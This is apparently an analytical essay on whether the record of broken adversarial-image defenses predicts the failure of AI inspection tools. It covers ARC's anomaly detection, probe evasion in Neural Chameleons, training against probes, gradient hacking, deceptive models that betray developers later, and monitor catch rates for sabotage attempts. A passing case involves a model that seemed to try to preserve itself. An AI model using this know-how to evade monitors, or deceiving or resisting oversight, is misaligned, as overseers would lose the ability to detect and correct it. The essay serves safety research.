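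Training against the estimate also applies the kind of optimization pressure that has made other inspection tools unreliable, so the estimator would have to stay accurate under it. Winer calls this part of the agenda half-baked. ARC does not yet fully understand any nontrivial example of how to turn structure into advice, and he says continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

### Detecting the right answer for the wrong reason

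ARC has also hoped to use explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers would first explain why a model does well on data they trust. When the model later did well on a new input, they would check whether the same explanation applied. In the diamond example, the cameras normally show a diamond because the diamond is there. If they show it because someone has tampered with them, that explanation doesn't apply and the detector raises an alarm.

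Winer writes that nobody has turned this hope into a precise mathematical conjecture or found serious evidence for it. He cannot say how the method would work and does not think anyone else at ARC can either. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly put the idea aside while it works on explaining why models perform well at all.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, had already criticized the idea in 2025. A robber might attack the vault with tiny robots that never appeared in the trusted data, and the AI might defeat them with tiny robots of its own. The diamond would be safe, but not for the usual reason, so the detector might raise a false alarm. The detector might also miss a deceptive model's betrayal. A model that always does whatever will gain it power in the long run behaves well in training and betrays its developers later for the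 same reason.

ARC proposed a way to tell tampering from unusual but honest behavior. If an AI fakes the pictures from two cameras and someone cancels half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty room. Canceling half of an honest AI's actions might let a robber take the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi pointed out that this test fails if the robber is also tampering with the cameras, and ARC had no answer to that case. An honest AI that stops defending one of the cameras would then leave the pictures in conflict too.

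Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, puts more weight on prediction. An explanation of why a model performs well in training should help predict when it will stop doing so, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. A reader of the post asked in the comments how ARC would notice that a chess program had decided to play badly. The reply was that no output would state that the program wasn't trying, but the estimated chance of winning would fall. Likewise, developers could estimate the chance that an investigation of the AI's actions would uncover something terrible, and this estimate should jump when the AI begins a takeover. This method would still miss a takeover that no investigation would reveal.

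### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's odds

Matolcsi left ARC because he had come to doubt its whole plan. He worried mainly about facts that have no explanation inside a network. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often appear together in its training data, and its weights contain no deeper reason. Anyone explaining the model has to leave some such facts unexplained. But if they also treat "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a fact about the data, they have explained nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi did not see how to decide which facts could be left unexplained.

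He also doubted that ARC could direct its effort to the right facts. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. An algorithm that looked for the best explanation might use all its compute rediscovering gravity and never get to the model's deception. He also doubted the no-coincidence principle. He cited the Hadamard conjecture, a simple statement about grids of +1 and −1 that mathematicians overwhelmingly believed, although ARC had found no simple argument for it.

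He also had practical objections to estimating low probabilities and to watching training. If a model behaves badly only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, any distribution written before someone finds those factors will give them an astronomically small probability. A correct estimate of the risk would then be too small to guide training. If a company is only fine-tuning a model it built years ago, nobody can watch the original training, so ARC might have to ask the company to start again.

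A colleague at ARC replied that explaining networks on purely mathematical tasks would be valuable even without solving the problem of brute facts. After further discussion, the colleague accepted that the problem was unavoidable in realistic applications, because developers train real models on real data. The colleague still thought it would be easier to tackle once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

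In 2026, ARC gave a bolder answer in a reply. It now intends to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting and to accept only facts about the outside world as given. It would have to explain why losing a queen makes a chess program less likely to win, instead of treating the queen's value as a fact of nature. ARC would also prefer the facts it accepts to be simple, such as "Obama follows Barack." The statement "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC should look for something simpler underneath it. ARC also said that the estimator could handle unimportant details by using more computing time, so ARC no longer has to choose what the explanation covers.

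This answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line, but it leaves even more to explain. Matolcsi did not dispute the new plan, saying he was no longer close enough to the work to judge it. In 2025 he had put the ambitious version's chance of success at about 0%, and said his former colleagues usually gave it 10% to 20%.

Christiano puts ARC's chance of success at about 10%. By success he means that ARC can automatically and efficiently find explanations of trained models, including those trained on real-world data, and can use the resulting estimates to answer questions it couldn't answer by sampling, all before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for everything a network does, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

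Christiano still considers the work worthwhile because he thinks there is a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, ARC acknowledged that it cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and called explaining the AlgZoo models a potential "huge milestone". If the approach is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

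## Does the record of broken defenses carry over to inspection tools?

Anyone who distrusts inspection tools because attackers broke the image defenses is relying on four premises:

1. Heuristic defenses fell because attackers optimized against them with full knowledge of how they worked.
2. Inspection tools will face comparable optimization pressure.
3. Inspection tools share the weakness that let attackers win, because they cover only part of a very large space.
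4. Only methods with something like a guarantee will last.

### Why the image defenses fell

Six of the ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study failed even against attackers who knew nothing about them. Carlini demonstrated an extreme case in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers. He took a defense that had recently appeared at a leading security conference and had 92% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When he ran the designers' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that makes a classifier more accurate is probably searching in the wrong direction, so Carlini reversed it by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

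Cases like this suggest that poor testing, rather than an attacker's knowledge, explains much of the record. But it can't explain the whole record. Designers had already tried adaptive attacks on the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study, and all thirteen were still much weaker than claimed.

In Carlini's explanation, attacks are easy for reasons that have little to do with special knowledge. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," he told the audience, because both use the gradient. An ordinary compiled program has no gradient, so people have to look for its bugs one at a time. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, he said that almost every attack consists of choosing a quantity to increase and a method of increasing it. The exceptions are those in which a person talks a chatbot into misbehaving.

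Knowledge of a defense therefore helped attackers mainly by giving them better feedback. A training process that receives an inspection tool's score can already optimize that score without any information about how the tool works. So the first premise is broader than it looks, and easier to apply to inspection.

The record is also a reason to be cautious about evaluations of inspection tools, even if nothing ever attacks the tools. Researchers overestimated image defenses for years, although robustness to small changes is unusually easy to check. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but he doubted that anyone could do the same for a defense of a language model, where harm has no simple mathematical definition. People who test tools for finding hidden goals have a similar problem, because nobody knows the right answer except in planted examples.

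### Whether anything attacks an inspection tool

In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that a security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But a training technique that gives an AI system good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because gradient descent does not change its tendencies to defeat the technique. Pope accepts that users attack deployed chatbots, but notes that the chatbots don't try to jailbreak themselves.

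Yudkowsky has also treated gradient descent as neutral. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes his exchange with Christiano, in which Yudkowsky contrasted gradient descent with optimizers too powerful for anyone to assume they were neutral.

Before coauthoring the lie-detector study, Adam Gleave argued that a neutral optimizer can still be dangerous. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from his organization FAR.AI, considers plans in which "helper" systems train or check a main AI system. A helper might be an interpretability tool, or a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The essay argues that the main system could end up exploiting a helper's errors even if the "adversary" is only a simple process such as gradient descent.

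Several results support this argument. Programs that generate adversarial examples are often far simpler than the networks they fool. Gleave's group trained an adversary against the Go program KataGo with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. An adversary that started from random weights could win decisively after only 0.3% as much training as KataGo, or after 6% as much when it played a hardened version. Reward models for language systems still give high scores to some gibberish. In another case, a system learned during training to fool human judges by only appearing to grasp an object.

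Pope and Gleave are mostly describing different situations. Gleave's main examples involve training a model repeatedly against a fallible judge, which Pope's technique does not do. Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments fit this reading, because a model trained with a weak detector learned to lie in ways the detector missed. Gradient descent did not need a goal of its own to produce this result. Whether inspection tools face similar pressure depends largely on how developers use the results.

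The essay itself gives auditing tools a low-to-medium risk of exploitation, compared with a high risk for reward models. A tool used only for evaluation gives the model no training signal from which to learn to beat it. The model may also have little information about which tests to expect. Many tools read the weights, which a model can influence only indirectly, for example by affecting its training data. Researchers call this "gradient hacking".

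Inspection would still put some pressure on the model because, according to the essay, developers would adjust the training and try again rather than abandon an expensive model after one failed check. A little feedback can help an attacker a great deal. The adversary trained against KataGo won only about 3% of its games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two Go programs it had never played. A human player on the research team learned its strategy and often beat Leela Zero after a few games of trial and error. People and programs adapt in different ways, but repeated retraining gives a model a similar chance to improve on a first attempt.

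A commenter thought the essay exaggerated the danger even for reward models, because a reward model that people keep correcting only has to be right about what the main system currently does. Poor robustness would then just mean that people must supply more corrections. Gleave replied that the number of corrections could grow exponentially if people had to correct most adversarial examples one by one, but he agreed that keeping people involved makes failures more gradual. Human correction helps inspectors less, because a person can often judge an answer but can't check an inspection tool's output by looking at a million activations.

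### Who moves last

An adaptive attacker moves last, because they design the attack after the defense is finished. An inspector can move last instead by freezing the finished model and examining it with tools that played no part in its training. Some of those tools may not have existed when the developers trained the model.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows how valuable it can be to train new probes after a model changes. The researchers trained language models to lower a probe's harmfulness score. When the probe stayed fixed, the model could evade it completely and still comply with harmful requests. But new probes trained from scratch on the finished model could still detect the harmfulness, so the training had not removed that information from the model.

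*Neural Chameleons* (2025) found that a model's learned evasion can carry over to new concepts and to probes built after its training ends. The researchers trained a model to evade probes for harmless concepts whenever a trigger appeared in its input. They then built new probes for safety-related concepts. The model had not been trained against these probes, but the trigger still made them miss many more cases at a setting that allowed 1% false alarms.

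However, the new probes were trained only on the model's activations recorded without the trigger, so although their designers moved last, they had no examples of the model hiding anything. An inspector who can produce the hidden behavior is in a much stronger position than one who has to guess what might trigger it.

A model might also prepare for inspection tools it has never encountered. Gleave suggests in an essay that a model that has long-term aims and understands its situation would expect other AI systems to check it. It might find a general way to evade them, since adversarial examples often work on systems other than the one they were designed for. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors defeat every efficient inspector, no matter when it inspects the model.

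The inspector also loses the advantage of moving last as soon as developers retrain the model in response to a finding. The inspector can regain it only by using another tool that works differently enough to catch what the first one now misses.

### Keeping the tools out of training

One way to preserve this advantage is to use inspection tools only for checking finished models. Chris Olah, who helped develop feature visualization and led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, supported an early version of this idea. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) gives his own interpretation after long discussions with Olah. In his account, the most important benefit Olah saw was that developers could examine a model with every available tool before releasing it and, if it had learned something dangerous, throw it away and train another. Hubinger adds that this works as long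 as the model isn't trying to deceive the tools.

Olah's team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly changes a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then uses only interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the pictures the network gets wrong. The inspector faces someone who planted the fault deliberately, and the inspector moves last.

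But Olah also hoped developers could use the tools in training to give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. He and his coauthors warned that a model might then learn to look right in the interface and fool the people using it.

Later researchers have argued more strongly for separation. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes their reasoning in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. They want interpretability to serve as a test set, like the data developers hold back from training to measure a model's performance fairly. Some call training on internals "the most forbidden technique".

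A commenter on Nanda's post argues that developers who train against bad behavior can still check the model's written reasoning, and if they train on that too, they can check its activations. If they then train on the activations and the warning signs disappear, they may have nothing left to check. The commenter also expects companies to assume, until somebody proves otherwise, that a useful technique doesn't cause models to hide bad behavior.

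Nanda is undecided about using these techniques in the most advanced models, but he opposes a taboo on researching them. He points out that all training rewards some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no basic reason to allow rewarding good behavior but forbid rewarding good internals. Some goals may even be easier to specify in terms of a model's internals, such as not behaving well only because it knows someone is watching.

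He also argues that gradient descent usually finds the solution that is easiest to learn. If a model can do well at its task only by defeating the tool, the tool has to be extremely robust. But if the model can also do well by behaving as intended, the tool only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behavior is to learn. Image defenses had to meet a much higher standard because their attackers were only trying to break them.

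Nanda also questions how much useful inspection ability there is to protect. He does not trust any existing lie detector, and thinks developers' use of interpretability to audit new models is still experimental. He notes that "internals" covers many tools, so training against one kind of probe might leave others working.

Nanda's main technical worry was about probes that developers retrain every hundred steps or so. A fixed probe may leave the model readable by other probes, but constant retraining could push the model to represent things in a way no probe can read. In the 2026 experiments with harmfulness probes, however, continuously updated probes made the models safer and more honest, and new probes could still detect both properties afterward. Nanda had said he didn't know whether his intuition was correct, and this result counts against it, at least for the properties in the study.

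The models improved, but they often responded to harmful requests by changing the task, writing placeholder text or giving empty or garbled answers instead of refusing. The probe had penalized signs of harm but provided no signal about what a good response would be.

These experiments weaken the case for an absolute ban but don't remove the need for a separate check. Developers could train against some tools and reserve others for that check, provided the reserved tools are of a different kind. Given the results in *Neural Chameleons*, another probe of the same type would be a poor choice. Gleave's essay similarly recommends isolating the main system from its helpers, and keeping the results of interpretability tools out of training when training doesn't need them.

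Technical inconvenience may not keep inspection tools out of training for long. Nanda expected that adding model internals to a leading company's training system would be a "massive pain", but a commenter thought the basic changes would take a few days. If the commenter is right, only a deliberate policy will keep the tools out of training.

### How much of a network a tool can cover

Random testing can miss harmful changes to an image, as the linear "cat" classifier showed, and it can also miss errors on unaltered inputs. In a simple example described in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 around the same center. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million samples, although most of the boundary's axes were wrong.

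To see how this can happen, suppose that a classifier squares each of a point's n coordinates, multiplies the squares by weights and adds up the results:

score = a₁x₁² + a₂x₂² + … + aₙxₙ²

The classifier labels a point "inner sphere" if its score, a weighted sum of its squared coordinates, is below 1. Half of the weights are 1.1 and the other half are 0.5, so their average is 0.8. The squared coordinates add up to 1 for a point on the inner sphere and 1.3² = 1.69 for a point on the outer sphere. A random point spreads this total fairly evenly over its coordinates, so an inner point scores about 0.8 and an outer point about 1.35, and the classifier labels both correctly. With 500 coordinates, a random point's score would have to be more than ten standard deviations from the average to cause an error.

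An opponent can instead put the whole total into one coordinate. The classifier then mislabels an inner point on an axis with weight 1.1 as outer, because it scores 1.1, and an outer point on an axis with weight 0.5 as inner, because it scores about 0.85. Every axis has an error, but random testing would almost never find one. An inspection tool that does well on a random collection of planted flaws could have the same kind of gaps.

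Inspectors have one advantage over people who defend image classifiers. Nobody can check every possible image, but a network has a fixed number of weights, and an inspector can read them all. According to Hubinger, Olah believed that people could eventually translate a whole network into understandable code if they put in enough work, even inspecting every neuron. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would describe the network faithfully instead of approximating it.

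Olah also thought that more capable networks could be easier to understand, because they have room to represent concepts clearly. He had found InceptionV1, an image network, more interpretable than the older AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until models reached about human level, after which their concepts would still be clear but increasingly alien. If so, inspection might cover networks well up to about human level and then get harder.

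Stephen Casper, who led the study of planted backdoors, has drawn a less hopeful conclusion from adversarial examples. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, then built a new training set with the network's wrong answers as labels. A person looking at the set might see birds labeled "bicycle" and bicycles labeled "bird". Yet a new network trained only on these pictures did well on unaltered ones. The alterations therefore contained patterns that people don't notice but that help distinguish birds from bicycles in unaltered pictures.

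Casper infers that image networks rely partly on useful patterns that people can't understand intuitively. An inspector who looks only for familiar concepts would miss part of what the network does, even after reading every weight. A complete explanation may still be possible, but it may have to use concepts that mean nothing to people. Casper acknowledges that Preetum Nakkiran produced adversarial changes with almost none of these useful patterns, but thinks they are atypical because Nakkiran had to search for them deliberately.

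Superposition is one possible common cause of adversarial examples and the difficulty of interpreting networks. It occurs when a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which would make neurons harder to interpret and might let an attacker disturb many features at once. Casper doubts that superposition explains adversarial examples, partly because the supporting experiment found only a correlation. Another researcher has disputed his reading of the evidence.

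A common cause could also be an advantage, and Casper argues that robustness research and interpretability research help each other. Adversarially trained networks produce clearer feature visualizations, and training networks to have clearer attribution maps tends to make them more robust. Inspectors can use adversarial examples to learn how a network fails, and attackers can show that an interpretability tool works by using its findings to fool the network. Casper also notes that all eleven proposals in Hubinger's 2020 survey of ways to build safe advanced AI call for interpretability tools or relaxed adversarial training. He thinks only methods that work with a model's internals are likely to catch a deceptive model whose trigger is hard to find.

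*Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives an example of how robustness can make networks more like people. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo adversarially trained image networks, then altered photographs to change the networks' answers. The changes had a Euclidean size of up to 30, compared with about 130 between two typical ImageNet photographs. To fool these networks, the changes had to mean something to people. People who saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds often changed their answers too, while random changes of the same size had no effect on them.

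The essay takes this as a sign that better training may remove much of the weakness. A commenter thought that adversarial training treats the symptoms, not the cause, and noted that it requires a limit on the attacker and correct labels for the altered inputs. Nobody can supply either for an AI system that might do anything. The result is encouraging for inspection mainly because it shows that the gap between what a network detects and what people recognize can shrink.

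### Whether only guarantees last

Adversarial training shows that a defense can last without a guarantee. Later attacks on the 2017 network confirmed the modest robustness its designers had reported but not proved. Certificates also held up, but they covered only narrow properties such as resistance to small pixel changes. A developer who accepted only methods with guarantees would therefore have had almost nothing to use against most real attacks.

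Gleave's essay offers a better precedent from cryptography. For decades, attackers broke each new cipher. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. But its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, had withstood more than twenty years of intense scrutiny when the essay appeared. Nobody has proved it secure, so in this report's terms it is a heuristic defense that lasted. Gleave uses this history to suggest that the balance in machine learning could also shift toward defenders.

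The essay still gave only a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterward, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It defined "solved" as meaning that nobody could exploit AI systems in practice to cause a catastrophe. Carlini was similarly discouraged by the record on images. He said in his talk that researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on the problem, and that progress on CIFAR-10 had looked steady until about 2020 and then leveled off.

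How useful an imperfect method is depends partly on what happens after a failed attempt. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that to an attacker, 70% robust accuracy means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works." If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in four is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

Now suppose that a monitor catches 70% of a model's attempts to sabotage its developers' work, and that they shut the model down the first time they catch it. The chance that the model gets away with four attempts in a row is

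0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%

An inspection tool that catches 70% of a model's attempts to evade it is weak protection if the model can keep trying after being caught, and strong protection if being caught once stops it. But even then, the tool helps only if the developers act on the warning and a single success isn't enough to cause a disaster, because the model's first attempt still has a 30% chance of going unnoticed.

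Combining safeguards can reduce that chance. If three safeguards each miss 30% of attempts for unrelated reasons, all three will miss only 2.7%, but if the same trick defeats all of them, they will still miss 30%. Gleave's essay therefore recommends different kinds of helpers, such as adversarial testing and mechanistic interpretability, so that at least one is likely to detect a problem. It cautions that a capable system might combine several tricks to fool them all.

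Nanda argues for interpretability as one such safeguard. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he no longer expected interpretability to provide a robust guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because models are too complex and messy. He didn't think any other approach would provide one either. But he thought even partial understanding could help developers test models, monitor them in use and investigate incidents. For example, his team examined a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself and found that it was just confused. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described another useful tool, which changes a model's activations so that it does not think it is being tested.

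Christiano is more worried that the existing safeguards will fail together. In *Returning to ARC*, he divides most current alignment research into three groups. The first tries to shape what models learn, but all of its methods could fail if very capable models do whatever training rewards, no matter how developers set up the training. The second tries to prevent harmful actions, but this will stop working once people can't recognize such actions even after an AI adviser points them out. The third tries to detect misalignment, but developers who detect it may have no good way to fix it.

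He therefore wants researchers to prepare a different approach now. He expects that if the existing methods fail, slowing AI development could give researchers months or years rather than decades, and people will be busy with immediate threats. His preferred backup is the Alignment Research Center's search for mechanistic explanations. He also counts the most ambitious interpretability research as a backup, because its advocates want tools reliable enough to train against, but he thinks it is less likely to succeed.

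Christiano also gives a strong argument against his own project. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that AI takes over anyway because developers don't apply them well enough. In that case, improving imperfect tools would do more good than looking for a new approach. He and Nanda agree that current tools offer no guarantee, and differ mainly on how much effort should go into finding something stronger.

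### Doing without an unfoolable evaluator

Carlini advised alignment researchers not to choose a problem that includes the whole problem of adversarial examples, because then "you're going to lose." In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner had proposed avoiding this by building AI systems that don't aim at a high score from an evaluator. He argued that a system with only that aim will search for plans that fool the evaluator. He didn't expect anyone to build an evaluator that could withstand such a search, even for a goal as simple as making diamonds.

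Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares only about how she would rate his behavior, while the other cares about working hard. They behave alike at first, but as they get smarter, the first looks for flaws in her judgment and might eventually find some odd gesture that makes her rate him absurdly highly. The second has no reason to look for such a trick, because it wouldn't help him work hard.

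Turner does not think the second child's values have to be perfect. One student may care a little more about grades and another a little more about learning, but both will study. A system that really wants diamonds will try to avoid thoughts that would fool it about diamonds, because being fooled would leave it with fewer. Pope makes a similar point about people, who can all behave badly under extreme pain or exhaustion but usually try to avoid such situations. He thinks the important question is whether a system seeks or avoids the inputs that would corrupt its values.

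Critics reply that developers still need a way to give a system the right values, which may be as hard as building a perfect overseer. A system that plans by searching for high-scoring options could also exploit errors in its own values, even without meaning to. Turner accepts that such errors can mislead a system, but expects them to do far less damage when the system isn't looking for them.

The larger uncertainty is which kind of system results from training. Christiano wrote in 2026 that current AI systems are "obsessively focused" on their immediate task, and that recent evidence made it seem more likely that future models will seek reward while trying harder to avoid penalties. Such a model would resemble the child who cares only about his mother's ratings. Turner's argument also concerns what a trained system aims at, so it doesn't settle whether developers should include inspection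 tools in the training signal.

Even if Turner is right, developers will have to find out which of the two children their model resembles. They can't tell from its behavior while the two children still act alike, so they will need to look at what causes that behavior.
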